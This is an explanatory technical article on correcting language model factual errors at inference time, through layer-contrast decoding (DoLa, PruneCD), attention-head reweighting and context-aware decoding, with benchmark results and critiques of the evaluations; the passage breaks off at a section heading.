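# Correcting language model errors at inference time by contrasting outputs, reweighting attention heads and adding activation vectors

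## How a model can hold the right answer and output another

A language model continues a passage by computing a probability for every possible next piece of text, selecting one, appending it and repeating. When it answers a question, it can draw on two sources, which *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) calls parametric and contextual knowledge. Training stores parametric knowledge in the model's weights. Contextual knowledge comes from the prompt, often from a document that a search system has retrieved. The two can disagree, and the model then outputs one answer even though its internal computation supports both. Some corrective methods address these conflicts by changing the computation at inference time, while the model runs, without changing the weights.

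*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that falsely states "The capital of France is Rome" and then asks for the capital of France. The parametric answer is the one the model gives from what it memorised in training, here Paris. The contextual answer is the one the text in the prompt states or implies, here Rome. A prompt on which the two differ is a knowledge conflict. Jin and colleagues use the terms "internal memory" and "external context" for the same pair, and other papers use "prior knowledge" and "context knowledge".

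### From tokens to an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. (Here Paris and Rome count as one token each.) A transformer, the design behind all the models discussed below, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

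$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the attention block's output and $m^{\ell}$ the feed-forward block's. This running vector is the residual stream.

The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and these weights sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the "value" vectors $v_j$ at those positions, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and an output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. If a head at the last position puts most of its weight on "Rome", it carries information about Rome to that position, where the model predicts the next token. GPT-2 XL, an older model that appears often in this research, has 1,200 heads in total.

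After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with an output vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the token's logit $z_w$, a raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Suppose Rome has a logit of 6, Paris has a logit of 5, and all other tokens have logits low enough to ignore. Softmax then gives Rome 73% and Paris 27%. The ratio between the two probabilities depends only on the logit gap, which is −1 here (Paris minus Rome). Any intervention that raises the gap by more than 1 makes Paris the more likely answer.

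Because the final vector is a sum, the logit gap is a sum too. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) use this property in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* to calculate how much each head contributes to one answer over the other. Most models also rescale the sum just before the output step, which complicates the calculation slightly. To continue with invented numbers, if some heads add 3 to the gap by retrieving Paris, others subtract 4.5 by copying Rome from the prompt, and everything else adds 0.5, the total is −1. Halving the copying heads' contribution would bring the gap to +1.25 and give Paris 78%. In practice, such an edit also changes what later layers add, so the actual shift can differ from the calculated one.

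Jin and colleagues found direct evidence that both signals are present at once. They took prompts on which GPT-2 XL gave the parametric answer and, in the middle to late layers, blocked attention from the last position to selected parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the false capital raised the probability of the parametric answer, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement lowered it. Within the same false statement, then, "France" made the answer "Paris" more likely and "Rome" made it less likely.

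Another way to look inside a model is early exit, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate layer to get a next-token distribution. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) attributes the method's success to the fact that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector changes gradually and the final output matrix can still yield meaningful predictions some layers before the end. In one example, the right answer is Olympia and the plausible wrong answer is Seattle. Seattle's probability stays similar across layers, while Olympia's rises in the higher layers. Seattle competes because it is a plausible word, not because a document misleads the model, so a right answer can lose even without a knowledge conflict. Early exit is still best treated as a rough instrument, because ordinary training doesn't optimize intermediate layers to produce readable predictions.

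### Substitution and coherent conflicts

The simplest way to create a knowledge conflict is to put a false answer into one short sentence or document, as in the Rome prompt. This is a substitution conflict. In a coherent conflict, a whole fluent passage supports the false answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) builds its coherent conflicts from a template that names the false capital, then describes it as the country's cultural and political heart before asking the question.

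Li and colleagues asked Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, to complete sentences about capitals and counted only the true capital as correct. Accuracy was 94.1% with no conflicting text in the prompt, 15.1% with a one-sentence substitution and 1.1% with a coherent conflicting passage. Results on one-sentence conflicts are therefore weak evidence of how well a fix will work against a persuasive document.

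Which answer a model gives by default also depends on the model and the fact. Yu and colleagues tested the Pythia and GPT-2 families, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that appear often in the training text, and that larger models gave it more often. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, similarly report that larger models tend to repeat memorised sequences against the prompt. But in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), Qwen3-8B favoured the contextual answer in 88% of cases on a standard conflict set. Anyone planning a fix should first measure the unmodified model on their own prompts, since its error may be the opposite of the one a published method was designed to correct.

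Two documents in the same prompt can also contradict each other, a case that *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) treats as a separate line of research. The model's memory can still influence which document it follows. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false statement about a capital, it chose the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time.

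### The test sets and what counts as correct

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from five test sets. Three of them contain knowledge conflicts, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and they differ in which source is scored as correct.

In NQ-Swap, the correct answer is the one given in the supplied document. Longpre and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and kept those whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. They then replaced every mention of the answer in the supporting document with another entity. In one example, they changed Germany to Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war in the First World War, so the correct answer to "Who did US fight in world war 1?" becomes Taiwan. The usual metric is exact match, which requires the generated answer to be the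 same string as the reference, apart from trivial differences such as capital letters.

A perfect score on NQ-Swap is not a realistic target. When Longpre and colleagues had people check a sample of substitutions of the same entity type, 84% read fluently and 82% led the reader to the intended answer, compared with 98% and 91% for the original documents. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) adds that a swapped document conflicts with the model's memory only if the model knew the original answer. Scoring methods also differ. The 88% for Qwen3-8B comes from comparing the likelihoods of two given answers, which excludes any third answer, while Li and colleagues measured 18.5% for Llama 3 8B by exact match. The two figures should not be compared directly, because both the models and the tests differ.

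Longpre and colleagues also report a memorization ratio, $M_R = p_o/(p_o + p_s)$, where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substituted ones. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 0.29. The ratio excludes the 30%, so a fix can lower it while producing more answers that are neither the original nor the substitute.

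MemoTrap also counts an answer as correct when it follows the prompt over memorised text, but its prompts contain an instruction instead of a document. A typical item is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "early": Better late than'. The correct ending is "early" and the memorised one is "never". The set has 936 examples and won a prize in the public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest scored the probability of the right ending relative to the wrong one. Later work on correcting these errors mostly uses exact match, and Li and colleagues report results separately for the set's four parts: proverb endings, proverb translations, endings to hateful statements, and questions on the history of science.

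World Capital does not define whether the true capital or the false one in the prompt is the correct answer, and three groups have used it differently. Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts, let the model write a sentence, and counted which of the two cities appeared in it. Jin and colleagues first discarded every country whose capital the model could not give without the false statement, so the remaining prompts all contradict an answer the model can give. Li and colleagues used a set of about 200 items, counted only the true capital as correct, and added the coherent passages.

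The other two sets measure factual accuracy with no planted false answer in the prompt. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When the model writes its own answer, it counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" counts as truthful under this rule, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately.

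TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice versions, and papers on decoding methods often quote these. MC1, as *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines it, is the share of questions on which the single true option has the highest probability. MC2 is the share of probability that falls on true answers, for which *TruthFlow* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_j p^{c}_j}{\sum_j p^{c}_j + \sum_k p^{i}_k}$$

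with $p^c$ for the correct and $p^i$ for the incorrect reference answers. Take a question with two true answers at probabilities 0.02 and 0.01 and two false ones at 0.04 and 0.03. Its MC2 is 0.3, and its MC1 is 0 because a false answer leads. A fix can move one score a long way and barely touch the other.

FACTOR, from Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues' *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023), tests models on longer text. Each example has a passage, its true next sentence, and three false versions that another model wrote by making small edits, such as moving an appointment from 1985 to 1987. The tested model is correct if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, so guessing scores 25%. There are 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from expert question-answer pairs. The test doesn't require the model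 to write anything, but the researchers also had people annotate over 1,200 model-generated completions and found that, across different models, a higher score predicted more factual writing. They didn't compare a single model before and after a fix.

### Two questions before any fix

These methods add no facts, so they can only strengthen a right answer that the model already represents. The simplest way to check for one is to ask the question without the misleading text, as Jin and colleagues did when they filtered their prompts. Li and colleagues' method, which rescales a few attention heads, brought Gemma-2b's accuracy under coherent conflict close to its accuracy with no conflict, but not above it. On capitals, the model scored 94.1% with no conflict, and the method raised its accuracy under conflict from 1.1% to 93.0%. On company founders, the model scored only 47.0% with no conflict,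 and the method reached 43.2%.

However, a failed check is weaker evidence of what a model knows than a passed one. Llama 3 8B scored 55.6% on plain questions about book authors before the edit and 86.5% on the same questions after it. Li and colleagues had chosen the heads using capitals alone, so the edit could hardly have supplied the authors' names, and much of that knowledge must have been in the weights without reaching the output. Lin and colleagues caution that there is no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer it does not give, and it makes sense to try several phrasings before concluding that a fact is missing. When the contextual answer is the right one, the check is easier because one only has to read the prompt to see whether it contains the answer.

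The other question is whether a model should follow the document or what it learned in training. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) argues for following the document. In its example, the prompt states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, still answers "Two" when asked how many Argentina has won, partly because its training data predate the third win. The document is right here but wrong in the Rome example, where a model that follows it more closely will repeat the error more reliably. The logit gap does not show whether the document contains an updated fact or misinformation.

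The operator therefore has to make the decision, based on where the documents come from and how quickly the facts change. Test scores already assume one choice or the other. A higher NQ-Swap score means the model outputs Taiwan more often, which is desirable for a system that reads a trusted, current database but a liability for one that reads the open web. An application that reads both needs a way to tell the cases apart, because any single setting will be wrong for some prompts.

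### Where to intervene

The balance between Paris and Rome can be shifted at four points in the computation. These points differ most in how much access to the model they require, and people who can reach a model only through a company's interface can often use only the second.

| Place | What the fix does there | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores of two layers | Layer contrast subtracts an early-exit reading from the final one | Read access to intermediate layers and the output matrix |
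| Output scores of two prompts | Context-aware decoding compares the logits with and without the document | Next-token logits for both prompts at every step, and control over which token comes next |
| Attention heads | Scaling or pruning changes the influence of memory heads, which push towards the parametric answer, and context heads, which push towards the contextual one | Read and write access to individual heads while the model runs |
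| Residual stream | A steering vector, added at a chosen layer, moves the output towards one answer | Write access to the residual stream, plus read access if the vector comes from the model's own activations |

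## Contrasting later layers with earlier ones

When a language model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State, the probability of the correct answer, Olympia, may have risen in the last layers, but not enough to overtake Seattle's. Layer contrast compares the model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer (an early exit) and favours the tokens whose probability rose most between the two. The best-known version, DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), needs no training and no second model.

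Chuang and colleagues based DoLa on a pattern in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model. They asked it which Nigerian first won the Nobel Prize, and in which year. When the model was about to write "Wole Soyinka" or "1986", its prediction kept changing up to the last few layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the prediction hardly changed after the middle layers. They took late changes as a sign that the upper layers were adding factual knowledge.

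### The procedure

For every new token, DoLa goes through five steps:

1. Run the model once. Keep the final next-token distribution $q_{\text{final}}$, and take an early-exit distribution $q_j$ from each layer $j$ in a chosen group of candidate layers.
2. Measure how much each $q_j$ differs from $q_{\text{final}}$ and select the layer with the largest difference. Its distribution is $q_{\text{early}}$.
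3. Keep only the tokens whose final probability is at least τ times that of the top token. This fraction τ is the plausibility threshold.
4. Give each remaining token $w$ the score below, and every other token a score of minus infinity.

$$F(w) = \log \frac{q_{\text{final}}(w)}{q_{\text{early}}(w)}$$

5. Apply softmax to the scores, choose the next token from the result, append it and start again.

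The measure in step 2 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $m$ as the average of the two distributions, it is

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q_{\text{final}}(w)\log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(w)}{m(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q_j(w)\log\frac{q_j(w)}{m(w)}$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when the two share no tokens.

Softmax undoes the logarithm in the score, so a token's new probability is its ratio $q_{\text{final}}/q_{\text{early}}$ divided by the sum of these ratios over all remaining tokens. For two rival answers that both pass the threshold, the logit gap changes in a simple way:

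$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{final}} - \text{gap}_{\text{early}}$$

The right answer therefore ranks above the competing answer whenever its odds against that answer improved between the early layer and the last one. The same applies to a wrong answer, because the formula does not depend on which answer is true.

Users have to choose the group of candidate layers, which Chuang and colleagues call a bucket. They split LLaMA-7B into layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the token's vector before any processing, and considered only even-numbered layers to save time. They split models with 60 or 80 layers into three or four buckets. They chose between buckets using validation data, which took two to four trial runs. The highest bucket worked best for TruthfulQA's short answers, and the lowest for FACTOR's long sentences and for mathematical reasoning. Chuang and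 colleagues suggest that long passages contain many words that carry no facts, and that lower layers suit these words better. Some models, such as MPT-7B, use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens. Users should exclude layer 0 in these models, because predicting the next token from that layer does little more than return the current one.

The usual threshold, τ = 0.1, removes tokens whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's, because very small probabilities vary unreliably between layers and can produce a high ratio by chance. It also keeps these tokens from displacing a word the model is already confident in. A word with a probability of 0.99 in both layers has a ratio of only 1, so without the threshold it would lose to any token whose probability rose between them. Once the top token's probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about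 0.91, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so layer contrast cannot change the choice.

The last setting is a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already written. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa tended to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning. The penalty improved results on two reasoning tests for DoLa but worsened them for ordinary decoding. A comparison of the two methods therefore needs results for ordinary decoding both with and without the penalty, to separate the penalty's effect from that of the contrast.

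### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. The final layer slightly prefers Seattle, and the early layer prefers it strongly.

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Stray token | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 300 | removed |

The threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, which removes the stray token. Without it, the stray token would rank first with a probability of 97%. Olympia's probability grew eightfold between the layers while Seattle's stayed the same, so Olympia ranks first with a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

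Now suppose the early layer gives both cities 0.001. The ratios become 500 for Seattle and 400 for Olympia, so Seattle ranks first with 0.56, the same as its share in the final layer counting only the two cities. Subtracting a flat distribution lowers every score by the same amount, so the ranking does not change.

The rule for choosing a layer makes this problem worse. If both early layers were in the same bucket, DoLa would choose the one that diverges more from the final layer. With all other tokens treated as one, the divergence is about 0.14 for the layer that favours Seattle and 0.52 for the flat layer. DoLa would therefore choose the flat layer and leave the error uncorrected.

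The contrast can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If we swap the two cities' numbers in the table, the model correctly prefers Olympia in both layers. But Seattle's probability is now the one that grows eightfold between the layers, so the contrast favors Seattle, with a probability of 0.89.

### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the four sizes of the first LLaMA model, which Meta released in 2023. The table gives scores in per cent without and with DoLa. The "truthful and informative" column combines two ratings of answers the model wrote itself on TruthfulQA. GSM8K is a set of primary-school maths word problems.

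| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, news | Truthful and informative | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

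These results made DoLa influential, but the two multiple-choice columns are hard to reconcile. MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points at every size, while MC1 moved by little more than a point at three of the four sizes. DoLa shifted a lot of probability between answers but rarely changed which answer ranked highest.

The scores for written answers also need care because they depend on how often the model declines to answer. LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38% of questions with ordinary decoding and to 8% with DoLa. Its truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its combined score rose because it answered more questions. For example, it had no comment on the effects of red shoes with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that they make it more difficult to hide. In other cases DoLa corrected an error, as when it changed the model's date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence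 from July 4, 1776, to August 2.

The experiments gave mixed support for choosing the layer separately for each token. Contrasting with layer 0 alone brought LLaMA-7B's MC2 to 61.7, so the choice of layer accounted for about 2 points of a 23-point gain. A single fixed layer, selected on validation data, scored 68.3, higher than choosing per token. But the best fixed layer varied with the data, from layer 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems to layer 2 on another. Choosing layers at random lowered FACTOR accuracy at three of the four model sizes.

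Chuang and colleagues also tried DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, which has about a third of a billion parameters. Its accuracy on FACTOR's news articles fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

### How the scoring inflated the gains

Part of the MC2 gain came from how Chuang and colleagues computed the score. They disclose in an appendix that they left out the final softmax in step 5 for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because scores were higher without it. With the softmax, LLaMA-7B's MC2 score is 52.2 instead of 63.8, which halves the gain. Its MC1 score hardly changes, at 31.9 instead of 32.2.

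Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, traced the difference to the length of the answers. A model's score for an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These are never positive, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. The raw contrast scores $F$ are mostly positive, so each additional token usually raises the sum. In an invented example, a false answer has two tokens with log-probabilities of −1 each, and a true answer has five tokens at −0.5 each. The false answer scores higher, at −2 against −2.5. If every token instead has a raw contrast score of 2, the true answer scores higher, at 10 against 4, only because it is longer. TruthfulQA contains questions on which the right answer is the longest option, and raw scoring gets these right because of their length.

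Da Silva and colleagues left out the layer contrast to show how much length alone could raise the score. They shifted the final logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. This raised Llama 3 8B's MC2 from 48.8 to 64.9. On the same model, DoLa scored 63.4 without the softmax and 48.8 with it, the same as ordinary decoding. A published MC2 gain from layer contrast is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the scores went through the softmax.

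The threshold also affects multiple-choice scores. A reference answer often contains words that the model would be unlikely to choose, and a threshold of 0.1 excludes many of them. Chuang and colleagues gave such tokens −1000 instead of minus infinity, to avoid ruining the scores of whole answers. In Da Silva and colleagues' runs, LLaMA-7B scored 31.8 on MC1 with a threshold of 0, close to the original result, but 25.5 with a threshold of 0.1, slightly below its 25.7 without DoLa. A threshold of 0 gave a higher MC1 than 0.1 on seven of their ten models. But on FACTOR, removing the threshold cut the accuracy of Pythia 6.9B from 46.4% to 28.3%. Reproducing a DoLa result therefore requires checking which threshold the code used for that test.

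### Results on other models

Da Silva and colleagues then measured DoLa on ten models from seven families, with the softmax in place. For each model, they tried four buckets, then six thresholds with the best bucket, and reported the highest-scoring setting. This procedure favours DoLa, because a user would have to choose the settings without seeing the test results.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, news |
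|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
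| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 gained clearly on both tests. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA and lost on FACTOR, and most of the others barely changed. Qwen 2 72B lost 17 points on MC2. The losses for Qwen 2 7B are less certain, because an appendix gives lower starting scores for that model than the main results do. The same study also tested function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. Even with the best settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five examples in only 52% of model-task combinations, and task vectors did so in only 35%.

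DoLa likely fails because the right and wrong answers gain probability at the same layer, which leaves little in the early layer to separate them. Da Silva and colleagues used early-exit readings to plot the probabilities of both answers at each layer on TruthfulQA. Both stayed low through most of the model and then began to rise steeply at the same layer. In the Olympia example, by contrast, the wrong answer is already strong in the early layer, and the right one gains probability later.

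The plots alone do not show that the subtraction has little effect, because two low probabilities can still differ by a large factor. Early-layer values of 0.0001 and 0.00001 look the same on such a plot, yet subtracting their logarithms would shift the gap by 2.3. But the benchmark scores also suggest a small effect, since the subtraction left them almost unchanged on most models.

The reason older models behave differently is still unclear. Da Silva and colleagues suspected a second training stage that many recent models go through. But in saved versions of OLMo, the steep late rise had already appeared after 100 billion training tokens, long before that stage. They also found no pattern across architectures. Gemma 2 9B even gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers, the opposite of a flat reading.

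### Flat readings and the choice of layer

In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how flat the early readings are. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions and calculated the entropy of each distribution, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The average entropy was 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early exits that DoLa selected. A completely uniform distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens has an entropy of 11.76, so the selected layers almost exactly matched the flat case in the worked example. On average, fewer than one of the full model's 25 most likely tokens was also in the early exit's top 25.

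The selection rule contributes to this result. DoLa consistently chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidate layers were the upper half of the model and layer 0 when they were the lower half. A nearly uniform next-token distribution from an early layer differs greatly from a confident final one, so the rule tends to select layers whose predictions contain nothing useful to subtract.

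Chuang and colleagues had seen more variation in LLaMA-7B when they let the rule choose among all even-numbered layers. Layer 0 differed most from the final layer for 76% of ordinary tokens but for only 36% of tokens in names. For names, the rule chose layer 22 or higher more than half the time. DoLa's assumption therefore has some support in the model they developed it on. It doesn't carry over to Llama 3.1, where DoLa left MC1 almost unchanged (38.6 to 38.7) and lowered MC2 from 58.6 to 56.7 in the PruneCD tests.

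### Errors the model makes with confidence

Wrong answers that a model gives with high probability are particularly harmful, because filters based on uncertainty miss them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested whether DoLa could remove them. They gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 4,422 factual questions and found 324 wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They allowed each method to lose no more than 3% of the model's right answers. DoLa reduced the count to 297, a drop of 8.3%, and kept 97.1% of the right answers. This was the best result among five methods, but sampling ten answers and taking the majority did almost as well, with 302.

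The method may lose more right answers than it removes confident errors. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answers about half of the paper's full set of questions correctly. If the same holds for these 4,422, losing 2.9% of the right answers means losing about 64, against 27 confident errors removed. Those 27 may not all have become right answers, because an error also drops out of the count if the model repeats it with an average probability below 0.95.

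The plausibility threshold explains part of this limit. In an answer with an average token probability of 0.95, many tokens exceed 0.91, and DoLa cannot replace those tokens at τ = 0.1. Lowering the threshold would allow more alternatives, but the right answer is often far down the list. In confident errors by an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the right token ranked first in only 3.8% of cases and below 50th in over 35%. Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers but did not find the right answer there. In many of these errors, the model seems to have no suppressed right answer for layer contrast to recover.

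They also found that in Mistral-7B the gap between the two leading tokens stayed at or below 0.3 until layer 26 of 32, then rose above 4 within three layers, which corresponds to odds of more than 50 to 1. The rise looked the same whether a confident answer was right or wrong. This is a more serious problem for DoLa than flat early readings, because DoLa treats a late gain as evidence for an answer. If wrong answers gain just as late, clearer early readings would not help in these cases.

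### Two attempts at repair

The simpler repair changes only how DoLa chooses the early layer. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) replaced the comparison of token distributions with a comparison of attention. They averaged the attention weights of all heads in each layer to measure how strongly the layer draws on each earlier token. One variant selects the layer whose attention pattern differs most from the last layer's. Another selects the layer whose attention is most spread out, and the third selects the layer whose attention is most concentrated.

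On LLaMA-7B, choosing the layer with the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5 to 62.8, but MC1 fell from 34.6 to 33.4. The best variant improved on DoLa's MC2 by 0.1 point on Mistral-7B and 0.5 on Gemma-7B. Choosing layers by attention could help where DoLa's choice was poor and a better layer existed, as may have been the case in LLaMA-7B, but it can't help if every layer in the bucket gives a flat distribution. The variant that looks for the greatest difference in attention also tended to pick the lowest layers available, as DoLa does.

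Results for ordinary DoLa, the starting point, also conflict. Sakai and colleagues report that it raises Mistral-7B's MC2 from 48.0 to 56.3, whereas Da Silva and colleagues measured no gain on the same version of the model. Sakai and colleagues follow the original evaluation protocol, which leaves out the final softmax on this test. If they also left it out, answer length could account for some or all of the difference. Their results on FACTOR are more modest. For example, LLaMA-7B scored 62.6% on the Wikipedia part with the best variant and 62.1% with DoLa.

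PruneCD goes further and replaces the early exit itself. It makes a weaker copy of the model by skipping a few layers in the middle while keeping the last ones, which turn a vague preference into a clear prediction. The copy uses the same weights and runs alongside the full model. To choose which layers to skip, Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time, measured how far the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA fell, and took the layers with the largest drops. In an eight-billion-parameter model they skipped between three and eight. The new score for a token is

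$$\log q_{\text{full}}(w) - \lambda \log q_{\text{pruned}}(w)$$

where λ sets how strongly the copy counts. They kept the plausibility threshold of 0.1 and the repetition penalty of 1.2.

The copy's predictions had an average entropy of 2.27, and 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matched the full model's, so the contrast now has meaningful predictions to subtract. Suppose the full model gives Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.40, as before, and the pruned copy gives them 0.45 and 0.15 (again invented numbers). The original gap of −0.22 becomes +0.88 at λ = 1 and +0.11 at λ = 0.3, so Olympia ranks above Seattle in both cases. At λ = 0.2 the gap is just below zero, and Seattle stays ahead. Yu and colleagues used values of 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA but only 0.1 to 0.3 on other question-answering sets. At those lower values, the method can change the answer only when the full model's top choices are close.

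The results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are consistent with this. On TruthfulQA, which had also guided the choice of layers, MC1 rose from 38.6 to 42.8. On TriviaQA, a set of 11,313 trivia questions, exact matches rose from 67.0% to 67.5%, or about 55 more questions. The largest gain outside TruthfulQA was on GSM8K, from 77.2% to 81.4%, and it remained when Yu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.2 for every task. GSM8K mostly tests reasoning, so the method may improve predictions in some general way without recovering many suppressed facts. Results were less consistent on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a model from a different family, where GSM8K improved from 51.6% to 54.1% but MC2 fell from 65.1 to 60.4.

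PruneCD raised the combined score for written TruthfulQA answers from 37.3% to 79.0%. Part of that rise reflects how the model declined to answer. With PruneCD, it often wrote "I have no comment" and then briefly explained why it was unsure. The automatic judges rated such replies as both truthful and informative, whereas the phrase alone scores zero for information. These replies may be better for the user, but they don't contain the fact the question asked for.

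PruneCD therefore resolves the objection about flat readings, but attention-guided selection mostly does not. Neither solves the deeper problem that a wrong answer can gain as much between the two predictions as a right one. In PruneCD, this would happen whenever the skipped layers support the wrong answer more than the right one. Choosing layers by their average effect on TruthfulQA does not prevent that on a particular question. The evidence for PruneCD also comes from the group that proposed it and from models with at most eight billion parameters.

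A user can check the assumption on their own model before generating any text. For questions with known answers, they can measure the logit gap between the right answer and its main rival in the final prediction and in the early or pruned one, then subtract the second gap from the first. They can then count how many wrong choices become right and how many right ones become wrong. If the two counts are close, neither a different bucket nor a higher λ is likely to help much. The check matters even more when the model's parametric knowledge conflicts with the context, because the subtraction favours whichever answer gained more in the later layers, and the user has no setting to choose between them.

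## Contrasting the output with and without the context

Context-aware decoding runs the model once with the document and once without it, then raises the scores of tokens that the document made more likely. Users can set the size of the increase with a single number, the contrast strength α, whereas layer contrast has no such setting. Shi and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, and most later variants keep their formula but choose α differently.

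### The procedure

For every new token, the method goes through four steps:

1. Prepare two prompts, one with the document and the question, the other with the question alone. Add the answer written so far to both.
2. Run the model on each prompt to get two logits for every token $w$, $z_{\text{with}}(w)$ and $z_{\text{without}}(w)$.
3. Combine them:

$$z_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}(w)$$

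4. Apply softmax, choose the next token from the result, append it to both prompts and start again.

An α of 0 gives ordinary decoding with the document in the prompt. Larger values subtract more of the model's output without the document.

The user decides which part of the prompt counts as context. For a summary, Shi and colleagues removed the article, leaving only the request to summarise it. For MemoTrap, they treated the instruction to end with "early" as the context, so the second prompt was just "Better late than". *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives the same formula for contrastive decoding in general, where the subtracted logits can come from any prediction the user wants to move away from.

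For two rival answers, the formula reduces to a rule about logit gaps. If the gap is the right answer's logit minus its rival's, then

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(\text{gap}_{\text{with}} - \text{gap}_{\text{without}})$$

The term in brackets is how far the document moved the gap. The method therefore moves the gap further in the same direction, whether or not that direction is right. Layer contrast scores tokens by a difference alone and has no equivalent of the first term.

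### A helpful case and a harmful one

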